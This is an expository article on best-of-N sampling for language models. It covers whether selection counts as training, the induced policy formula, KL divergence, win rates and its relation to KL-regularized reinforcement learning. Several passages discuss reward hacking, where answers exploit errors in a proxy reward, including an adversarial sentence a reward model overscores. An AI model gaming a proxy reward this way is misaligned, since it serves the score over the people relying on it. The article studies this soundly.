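# Is best-of-N selection a form of training, and what policy does it induce?

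## Best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning and the question

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without altering the model. A program sends the model the same prompt N times, a scoring function rates the N answers, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it one of the most widely used methods of inference-time alignment, which means improving a model's answers when it is used rather than beforehand. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

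The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods can use the same score, and both give the user higher-scoring answers than the original model would. Whether best-of-N counts as training depends largely on what "training" means, and researchers have used the word both to include best-of-N and to exclude it since the method's early days.

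### Policies and rewards

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, treats the prompt x as the situation, the complete answer y as the action, and the model as a policy π(y|x). The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, determine its probabilities. Software normally draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time, and best-of-N depends on that variety. The unmodified model that supplies the candidate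 answers is called the reference policy, π_ref.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how a team at OpenAI built one. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They then took a language model, attached an output that produces a single number r, and trained it so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice:

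P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

A reward model's output is a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality somebody wants. The two can differ for ordinary reasons. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time, so the training data was itself noisy. The resulting model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Lambert describes such scores as at best correlated with how well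 a chat model serves its users.

Nobody can look up the true reward of an arbitrary answer, so experimenters often build a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the data on which they trained the proxy, and they could then use it to score as many answers as they liked. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of unit tests can supply the score directly, which removes much of the noise. Even then, as Liu and colleagues point out, the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, a program can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain.

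### KL divergence and the regularized objective

Both methods shift probability from some answers to others, and researchers need a way to say by how much. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one of them is better. Draw twice and keep the better result. The worse answer now comes out only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time, so a 50/50 split has become 25/75. The divergence is

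0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) = −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In this example, its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, reached when the better answer comes out every time. The divergence depends on direction, unlike an ordinary distance. Measured from the old distribution to the new one, the same shift is 0.144 nats.

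OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of optimizing proxies, describes a policy that redraws until its answer lands in some chosen set. This policy's divergence from the original is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw from the original lands in that set. Restricting a model to the top 1% of its own answers therefore gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

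Reinforcement learning on language models generally uses this quantity as a brake. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application, the policy starts as a copy of the language model, and a penalty proportional to the KL divergence keeps it from moving too far from the original. The full objective, for a given prompt, is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

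where E stands for the average over answers drawn from π. In words: earn as much reward as possible, but pay β units of reward for every nat of movement. Suppose that in the two-answer example the better answer earns 1 and the worse earns 0. Going from 50/50 to 25/75 lifts the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75. With β = 1 the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.619, so the move pays. With β = 3 the objective falls to 0.358 and the model would have done better to stay put.

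Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps answers close to the reward model's training data, where its scores are somewhat reliable. They set β to 0.05 for their main runs and approached the maximum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that generates answers, scores them and changes the weights in many steps, each kept small. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way took roughly 320 GPU-days.

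### The procedure and its history

Best-of-N needs none of that machinery. For one prompt with N = 4, the program draws four answers independently from the reference policy, and the reward model scores each one. In one row of a worked example in Lambert's textbook, the scores are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The program returns the second answer, which has the highest score, and discards the other three. With N = 1, it would have returned the first answer, which scored 0.4.

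If another user sends the same prompt a minute later, the program draws four new answers from the same probabilities, and the winner may be a different text with a different score. Selecting a winner doesn't change the model. The size of the winning margin also doesn't affect which answer the user sees, so the second answer would still have been shown if it had scored 80 instead of 0.8. The method does require more computation at the moment of use, because the program must generate and score N answers for every reply.

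In work on human feedback, best-of-N sampling goes back at least to Stiennon and colleagues, who introduced it in an appendix as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries per post, kept the highest-scoring one, and called the result "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training." The optimization was mild by their calculation, since best-of-8 moved 1.2 nats from the reference policy and best-of-512 moved 5.2, compared with 18 and 14 for their two final reinforcement learning policies. They then sent some of the selected summaries to their human labelers and used the resulting comparisons to help train later reward models.

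Best-of-n sampling had a more prominent role in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching and reading the web. For each question, the system sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary single answers 68% of the time, while a version trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model won 58% of such comparisons. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the best-of-64 system browsed and wrote 64 times for each question. *WebGPT* is also ambiguous about whether best-of-n counts as training. It lists the method last among its "four main training methods," but notes in the same entry that it "requires no additional training."

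The terminology is not settled. OpenAI gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-N. "Reranking" is accurate enough, but "rejection sampling" is looser. In statistics, it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding draws that fail a test, so that the remaining draws follow a distribution that is harder to sample directly. Lambert, like many practitioners, reserves the term for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the winning answers. He calls best-of-N a "close relative" that omits the fine-tuning. A reader who sees "rejection sampling" in a paper therefore has to check whether the procedure changed the model's weights.

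### Three senses of "training"

The two remarks in *WebGPT* stop looking contradictory once one separates three things that people mean by training.

The most literal sense of training is changing a model's weights, which best-of-N does not do. If the scoring function is removed after a million prompts, the original model remains, unchanged. In this sense, Liu and colleagues can write that best-of-N uses the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective."

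Training can also mean changing the distribution of outputs. A user who saw only a long run of answers from the two-answer model, a quarter of them bad and three quarters good, could not tell whether a retrained model had been sampled once per answer or the original had been sampled twice. Beirami and colleagues accordingly treat best-of-N as sampling from a new policy. We can naturally call this the induced policy, meaning the distribution over final answers that the whole procedure produces. It has an exact formula. Recent work takes the idea for granted. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate how good such policies are from logged data, much as one would evaluate a trained model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the model's own distribution and the distribution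 of the answer that best-of-N returns.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximizing the regularized objective is equivalent to bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to a particular target distribution. On this view, reinforcement learning changes the weights in order to reach a distribution, and one can ask whether other methods could reach it too.

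The remaining sense is applying selection pressure toward an objective. It overlaps with the second sense, but each can occur without the other. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, changes a model's outputs without favoring answers that score well on any measure. If a model always gives the same reply to a prompt, best-of-N can apply strong selection pressure without changing the output. In normal use, though, best-of-N selects answers by score, and a larger N makes the selection stricter. OpenAI uses KL divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done," whatever the method. Gao and colleagues similarly treat reinforcement learning and best-of-N as two ways of optimizing the same proxy.

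Best-of-N therefore fails the literal test and passes the other two, but one more step, distillation, makes it pass all three. Distillation trains a model to match the best-of-N distribution in a single draw, which avoids generating N samples for each response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions several efforts to do this.

The definition of training matters because people worry about training for specific reasons, which may not all belong to the same sense of the word. One worry is reward hacking, in which answers score well by exploiting errors in the proxy. Another is goal drift, a change in what a model or agent pursues that would last beyond any single answer. A developer who leaves the weights alone and searches over a thousand candidates per prompt has avoided training in one sense but done a fair amount of it in the other two. Which of these risks has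 the developer avoided by not changing the weights, and which come with selection itself?

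## The output distribution that best-of-N produces

Suppose a program picks N numbers independently between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The largest falls below a threshold t only if all N do, which happens with probability t^N. The formula for the best-of-N policy and most of what researchers have proved about that policy follow from this fact.

### Deriving the policy

Beirami and colleagues make the connection by placing all of a model's possible answers to a prompt on a line from 0 to 1. The answers are in order of score, with the worst on the left, assuming for now that no two have the same score. Each answer occupies an interval as long as its probability under the reference policy. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line and returning the answer whose interval contains it. Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the answer at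 the rightmost one, which has the highest score.

The right end of an answer's stretch, F(y), is its reward rank, meaning the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. The left end, F⁻(y), is the share that score strictly lower. The rightmost of the N points lands between the two ends with probability

π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

and this is exactly the policy that best-of-N induces.

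For example, suppose a model gives a poor answer with probability 0.3, a fair one with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.1. The stretches run from 0 to 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. With N = 2, the poor answer is selected with probability 0.3² = 0.09, the fair one with probability 0.9² − 0.3² = 0.72, and the good one with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With N = 16, the poor answer's probability is near zero, the fair one's is 0.185 and the good one's is 0.815. As N grows, the fair answer's probability rises at first because it beats the poor one, then falls because the candidates more often include a good one.

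Scores often tie in practice, and Schweisthal and colleagues extend the result to a program that breaks ties at random. F⁻ and F then mark the two ends of a group of tied answers, and answers within the group keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference policy.

### How far an answer's probability can move

Dividing the new probability of an answer by the old one, which is F − F⁻, gives a multiplier:

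π_N(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = (F^N − F⁻^N) / (F − F⁻) = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)·F⁻ + … + F⁻^(N−1)

The sum on the right has N terms, and none of them exceeds 1. Best-of-N therefore cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as before. In the example, the good answer becomes 1.9 times as likely with N = 2 and 8.1 times as likely with N = 16.

Best-of-N can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it, so it can never return an answer that the model could not produce. The chance that at least one draw produces a given answer is at most N times the chance on a single draw. This limit doesn't depend on the score, so it holds for any rule that returns one of N independent draws, even one designed to pick harmful answers. If a model produces some harmful answer once in a billion draws, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a million replies.

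The formula also uses only the ranks of the answers, not their scores. Squaring a set of positive scores, or taking their logarithms, doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change the induced policy. The program can work without numerical scores if it has a way to determine which of two answers is better. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the size of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty β.

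A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see the probability of a complete answer, but it can easily estimate the answer's rank by drawing a few hundred answers to the same prompt and counting how many score lower. Schweisthal and colleagues use such counts to weight each logged answer by its multiplier when they estimate the quality of a best-of-N policy.

### Long answers and the continuous formula

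A paragraph of text is one of an enormous number that the model might have written, and each has a tiny probability. The two ends of its stretch then nearly coincide. If Q stands for both, each of the N terms in the multiplier is about Q^(N−1), and the policy becomes

π_N(y|x) ≈ N · Q^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this version, which is exact when the scores vary continuously. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the answers are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and larger numbers are better. Best-of-n then returns the number y with density n·y^(n−1).

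With N = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. Answers ranked above 0.63, which make up 37% of the reference policy's output, become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With N = 16, this threshold rises to 0.83, and the median answer is about 2,000 times less likely than under the reference policy.

When N is large enough, even a high-scoring answer can become less likely under best-of-N than under the original model, because some higher-scoring answer nearly always turns up. An answer that scores higher than 99% of what the model writes is 37 times as likely as it was originally at N = 100, 20 times as likely at N = 256, and only 0.04 times as likely at N = 1,000. Schweisthal and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one logged answer for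 each of 3,973 problems. After weighting for N = 256, those answers carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, since best-of-256 would hardly ever have returned most of them.

### The KL divergence, and a correction

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the answers that best-of-N returns. In the continuous case that is

ln N + (N − 1) × (the average of ln Q).

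The winner's rank Q is the largest of N uniform numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/N. Hence

D_KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law roughly explains the result by comparing best-of-N to restricting the model to the top 1/N of its answers, which would give a divergence of ln N. The exact divergence is up to one nat lower because the winner is often somewhat below the top 1/N.

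OpenAI stated the formula for distributions with no point masses, where no single answer has a probability above zero. A language model never quite meets that condition, but for years researchers used the formula as if it were exact. Stiennon and colleagues' figures for best-of-8 and best-of-512 match it. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower.

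The counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only if all N samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. The exact divergence is therefore ln 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the entropy of a distribution over two outcomes with probabilities p and 1−p. At N = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats, but the true value is 0.46. By N = 16, the true value is very close to its upper limit of ln 2, while the formula gives 1.84 nats and grows without limit as N increases.

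The formula overshoots because it treats every point on the line as a separate answer. The continuous curve gives points near the right end of a stretch larger multipliers than points near the left end. But if the whole stretch belongs to one answer, that answer has a single multiplier, the average over the stretch, and this averaging reduces the difference between the two distributions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, turns this idea into a second proof using the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. This proof also covers tied rewards and infinite sets of answers.

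How much the correction matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. If N = 1,000 and no answer is likelier than one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Gui and colleagues accordingly regard the formula as nearly exact for language models in general, which seems right for long, open-ended answers. But when Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at N = 20.

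The true divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, a model has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As N grows, the divergence soon levels off near ln 4, or 1.4 nats, because the program reliably returns the best of the four common answers. It stays there until N reaches the thousands and the rare answer begins to appear among the candidates, then climbs toward ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Tests that stopped at N = 100 would show almost no sign of the answer that the program almost always returns at N = 100,000.

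Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate that follows such steps more closely. It uses the reference model's probability of the winning answer, so it requires more access to the model than rank-counting does. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. The researchers did not have a proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases.

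The correction makes best-of-N compare more favorably with other methods. Studies often compare methods by how much reward they gain for a given divergence, and those that used the formula overstated best-of-N's divergence.

### Win rate

If there are no ties in reward, a best-of-N answer beats a single answer from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1). If we draw N + 1 answers from the reference policy and set one aside at random as the opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The opponent is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins otherwise. N/(N + 1) is also the average reward rank of the returned answer, measured as the fraction of the reference policy's answers that it beats.

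If a tie counts as half a win, as it does for Beirami and colleagues, N/(N + 1) becomes an upper bound on the win rate. In the coin example, the win rate can't exceed 75%, because the ordinary flip is also good half the time, and then selection can at best tie.

| N | KL formula (nats) | Win rate without ties | True KL, coin flip (nats) | Win rate, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.13 | 62.5% |
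| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 0.69 | 75.0% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes early. Going from one draw to 16 raises it from 50% to 94%, and going on to 60,000 adds less than six points. The KL divergence keeps rising, but slowly, since each doubling of a large N adds about 0.69 nats. OpenAI considers this slow growth the method's main limitation, because a large amount of optimization takes an impractical number of samples.

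These win rates hold only under the score used to pick the winner. By the formula, *WebGPT*'s best-of-64 answers should score higher than single answers 98.5% of the time under its own reward model, but people preferred them only 68% of the time. Noisy human judgments and an imperfect reward model both contribute to the gap.

### Pass/fail verifiers

Unit tests and proof checkers often return only a pass or a fail, which produces ties on a large scale. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers pass. If at least one of the N candidates passes, the program returns a random one of those. If none does, it has to return a failing answer. *T1* (2025), a paper on verification for small language models, analyzes the same rule. The induced policy is therefore a mixture of two simple distributions:

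- with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, the reference policy conditioned on passing;
- with probability (1−p)^N, the reference policy conditioned on failing.

With p = 0.1 and N = 16, the program returns a passing answer 81% of the time, and each passing answer is 8.1 times as likely as it would be without selection. This multiplier can approach but not exceed 1/p, which is 10 here, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats. The coin flip is the case where p = 1/2.

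A verifier of this kind doesn't change the proportions among the answers that pass. If three quarters of the model's passing programs are readable, three quarters of the passing programs that best-of-N returns will be readable too, whether N is 5 or 5,000. Errors that the verifier misses also keep their share of the passing answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a system gives no answer when nothing passes, its chance of giving a correct answer is the chance that something passes multiplied by the share of passing answers that are correct. Suppose that a model is right 20% of the time, and that its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of all answers are right and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass, so 26% pass in total. One sample yields a correct answer 18% of the time and ten samples 66%, but no number of samples can raise this above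 18/26, or 69%.

If the number of draws isn't limited, a program can keep sampling until an answer passes. The output distribution is then the reference policy conditioned on passing, and sampling takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability that a draw passes. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat and also apply it to continuous scores, where an answer passes if its score reaches a chosen threshold. With the threshold set at the top 10%, the method takes ten draws on average, has a divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference policy and wins 95% of comparisons with ordinary answers. Best-of-26 has about the same divergence and a slightly higher win rate, 96%, but needs 26 draws.

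Many scores fall between a pass/fail check and a continuous scale. An AI judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 sorts them into ten tied groups, and the exact formula applies to each group as a whole. If 5% of the model's answers earn a 10, best-of-N can make them at most 20 times as likely, and beyond that a larger N has no effect. A finer score has no such limit. As N grows, the outcome depends on a smaller and smaller share of answers at the top of the scale. Iyengar treats it as an empirical question whether those answers are correct more often than answers that meet a simple pass mark.

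## The reinforcement learning problem that best-of-N solves

Best-of-N multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that rises with the answer's rank. The optimal policy in KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same form, except that the factor depends on the score itself. The two policies are identical if the reward is a suitable function of rank instead of the score. Best-of-N therefore solves a reinforcement learning problem exactly, though usually not the one a developer would set when training with the same reward model.

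### The tilted optimum

For a single prompt, the regularized objective is a sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

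π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to treat reward maximization as a sampling problem, in which a policy scores well on the objective by drawing answers from a distribution close to π*. Statisticians call π* a tilted distribution because it shifts the reference policy's probability toward answers with high rewards.

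In the earlier example, two equally likely answers earn rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, which raises its probability to 73% and the objective to 0.620. Best-of-2 picks the better answer 75% of the time and has an objective of 0.619. With β = 3, the optimal policy picks the better answer only 58% of the time and has an objective of 0.541, compared with 0.358 for best-of-2.

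*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*, so we can shift the rewards until the highest is zero. Then e^(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that a judge accepts the answer. π* is then the distribution of the model's answers given acceptance. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In the extreme case of a pass/fail test, where the reward is zero for passing and minus infinity for failing, π* is the same distribution as redrawing until an answer passes.

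Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, no matter how good the reward function is. The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target distribution from the method used to reach it, so sampling methods can be used to target the same distribution without changing the weights. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that such limiting results only suggest what trained policies do in practice.

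### Best-of-N and the logarithm of rank

For long answers, the best-of-N policy is N · Q^(N−1) · π_ref(y), where Q is the answer's reward rank. Writing the power as an exponential gives

π_N(y) = N · π_ref(y) · e^((N−1) ln Q).

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the tilted optimum with reward ln Q and β = 1/(N−1). A larger N means a weaker penalty, so β is 1 for best-of-2 and 0.01 for best-of-101. With N = 1, β is infinite and the policy stays at the reference.

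When single answers have sizable probabilities, Sessa and colleagues add a correction to the reward:

ln F + (1/(N−1)) × ln[1 + F⁻/F + … + (F⁻/F)^(N−1)]

As before, F is the share of reference answers that score no higher, and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower. The model in the earlier example gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a fair one 60% and a good one 10%. With N = 2, the three rewards are −1.20, 0.18 and 0.64, and tilting with β = 1 gives 9%, 72% and 19%, the same probabilities as before. The correction never exceeds (ln N)/(N−1), which is under 0.05 at N = 100.

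This identity is informative because its reward is simple. The reward depends only on rank, and for long answers it is the same function for every N. Without a simple reward, an identity of this kind can be uninformative, because nearly any policy π is optimal for some reward. For example, r = β ln(π/π_ref) works for any π that never returns an answer the reference policy couldn't produce.

Taking the logarithm of the rank widens the gaps between low-ranked answers and narrows the gaps between high-ranked ones. An answer at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, the median answer −0.69, an answer at the 99th percentile −0.01 and the best possible answer 0. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median therefore adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the 99th percentile to the top adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the reward does more to discourage bad answers than to encourage excellent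 ones. They conjecture that this, along with ignoring the size of scores, makes it harder to hack than a raw reward. But β shrinks as N grows, so small differences at the top matter more. At N = 1,000, the 0.01 difference makes the top answer's multiplier about 23,000 times that of an answer at the 99th percentile.

Ranks also put all prompts on the same scale. Suppose a reward model's scores for one prompt are spread evenly between 5.0 and 5.1, and its scores for another between 0 and 10. Tilting by raw reward with β = 1 would hardly change the distribution of answers to the first prompt, but would shift the distribution for the second by a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. Best-of-N shifts both equally far, even if the score differences on the first prompt are only noise.

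### The best trade of win rate for divergence

A policy's win rate against the reference policy is the average rank Q of its answers. Maximizing win rate for a given KL divergence is therefore another regularized reinforcement learning problem, with reward Q instead of ln Q. Gui and colleagues showed that, for continuous scores, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to e^(cQ), where c depends on the allowed divergence.

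Best-of-N comes very close to the optimal policy. At the divergence of best-of-2 (0.19 nats), where the gap is largest, the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. By N = 16, the figures are 94.13% and 94.12%. At N = 2, the optimal policy makes the very best answers 2.5 times as likely and keeps about a quarter of the probability of the very worst, while best-of-2 can only double the probability of the best and nearly eliminates the worst.

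Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal" on these grounds, which is fair if the goal is win rate. They acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when scores have an absolute meaning, since a narrow win and a large one should then count differently. They also warn that KL divergence may not capture the changes people care about. In their experiments with trained models, answer length varied widely in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect.

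### When raw scores give nearly the same policy

Developers who train with reinforcement learning often use the score itself as the reward, rather than its rank. Best-of-N then only approximates the optimal policy, but the approximation can be good for well-behaved scores.

Suppose that the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting by e^(r/β) raises the mean by 1/β, leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and produces a divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the original model. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats and an average score 3.24 above the original mean. A tilted policy with the same divergence has a β of about 0.29 and an average score 3.44 above the original mean. The two policies differ more in spread, with a standard deviation of 1 for the tilted policy and only about 0.35 for best-of-1,000. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives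 a general link between n and an effective β by approximating the distribution of the highest score.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N and the optimal policy converge under strong assumptions. Their model is memoryless, so it draws each of the m tokens in an answer independently from the same distribution. The reward is the sum of a separate contribution from each token. They let N grow as e^(mδ), where δ is a fixed number of nats per token, and compare best-of-N with the optimal policy at a divergence of mδ. As m grows, the mix of tokens in the best-of-N answer approaches the optimal policy's mix, so the average reward per token becomes the same.

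The theorem shows that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the length m, goes to zero, so the total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than m. The theorem also assumes a far larger N than is practical. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would require e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21. In real models, each token depends on the previous ones, and best-of-N makes tokens depend on each other even when they are independent in the original model. Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests outside the theorem, using random distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for any N up to 1,000.

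### One very high score

The policies no longer agree when a few scores are extremely high, and they can differ greatly. In an example from a 2022 forum debate, a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Each sentence is equally likely.

Best-of-N returns the adversarial sentence whenever it is among the candidates. For small N, this happens with probability about N in a million. The tilted policy multiplies the sentence's probability by e^(100,000/β) before renormalizing.

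| Policy | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0001% | 50.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0016% | 94.1 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 1.0% | 99.99 |
| Tilted, β = 100,000 | 0.0003% | 50.0 |
| Tilted, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| Tilted, β = 7,000 | 61% | 50.1 |
| Tilted, β = 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50.8 |
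| Tilted, β = 10 | over 99.99% | 90.0 |

No value of β gives a good result. For the policy to clearly favor good ordinary sentences over bad ones, β has to be comparable to the differences in their scores, so 100 or less. But β has to be above about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence's probability below one half, and at that level the policy barely favors a sentence that scores 100 over one that scores 0.

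The difference comes from the reward scale, not from training itself. A developer who capped all scores at 100 before tilting with β = 10 would get the adversarial sentence about once in 100,000 answers, and one who used log rank as the reward would be training toward the best-of-N distribution. Best-of-N rarely returns the adversarial sentence because the reference policy rarely writes it, not because best-of-N detects the error. With a million draws, it would return that sentence 63% of the time.

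### Sampling from the tilted optimum

A program can also draw from the tilted optimum without any training. The exact method is rejection sampling in the statistical sense:

1. Draw an answer y from the reference policy.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
3. Return y if u is less than e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score that any answer can get. Otherwise, start again.

On each attempt, the program draws and accepts answer y with probability π_ref(y) × e^((r(y) − r_max)/β). This is proportional to π*(y), so the accepted answers follow the tilted distribution. The expected number of draws is e^(r_max/β)/Z, which is also the largest factor by which tilting raises any answer's probability. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the program accepts the better answer every time it draws it and the worse one 37% of the time, so it needs 1.46 draws on average.

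The same procedure works with ranks. A program that accepts an answer with probability Q^(N−1) produces the best-of-N distribution and needs N draws on average. Best-of-N also uses N draws, but it doesn't require knowing Q.

In practice nobody knows r_max. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers per prompt. Estimating r_max from a sample can change the result completely. In the outlier example with β = 10, an exact sampler would reject almost every ordinary sentence and need about a million draws on average to find the adversarial one. A sampler that took r_max from 64 draws would almost always get a value just below 100 and return an ordinary sentence with a score of around 90, which would serve the user much better than the exact optimum.

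Exact sampling also has no limit on its running time. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyzes a version that stops after n rejections and returns one more draw without testing it. If each draw is accepted with probability a, the output follows the tilted policy with probability 1 − (1−a)^n and the reference policy otherwise.

Soft best-of-N fixes the number of draws in another way. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it, the program draws N answers and then picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability

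e^(r_i/λ) / (e^(r_1/λ) + … + e^(r_N/λ)).

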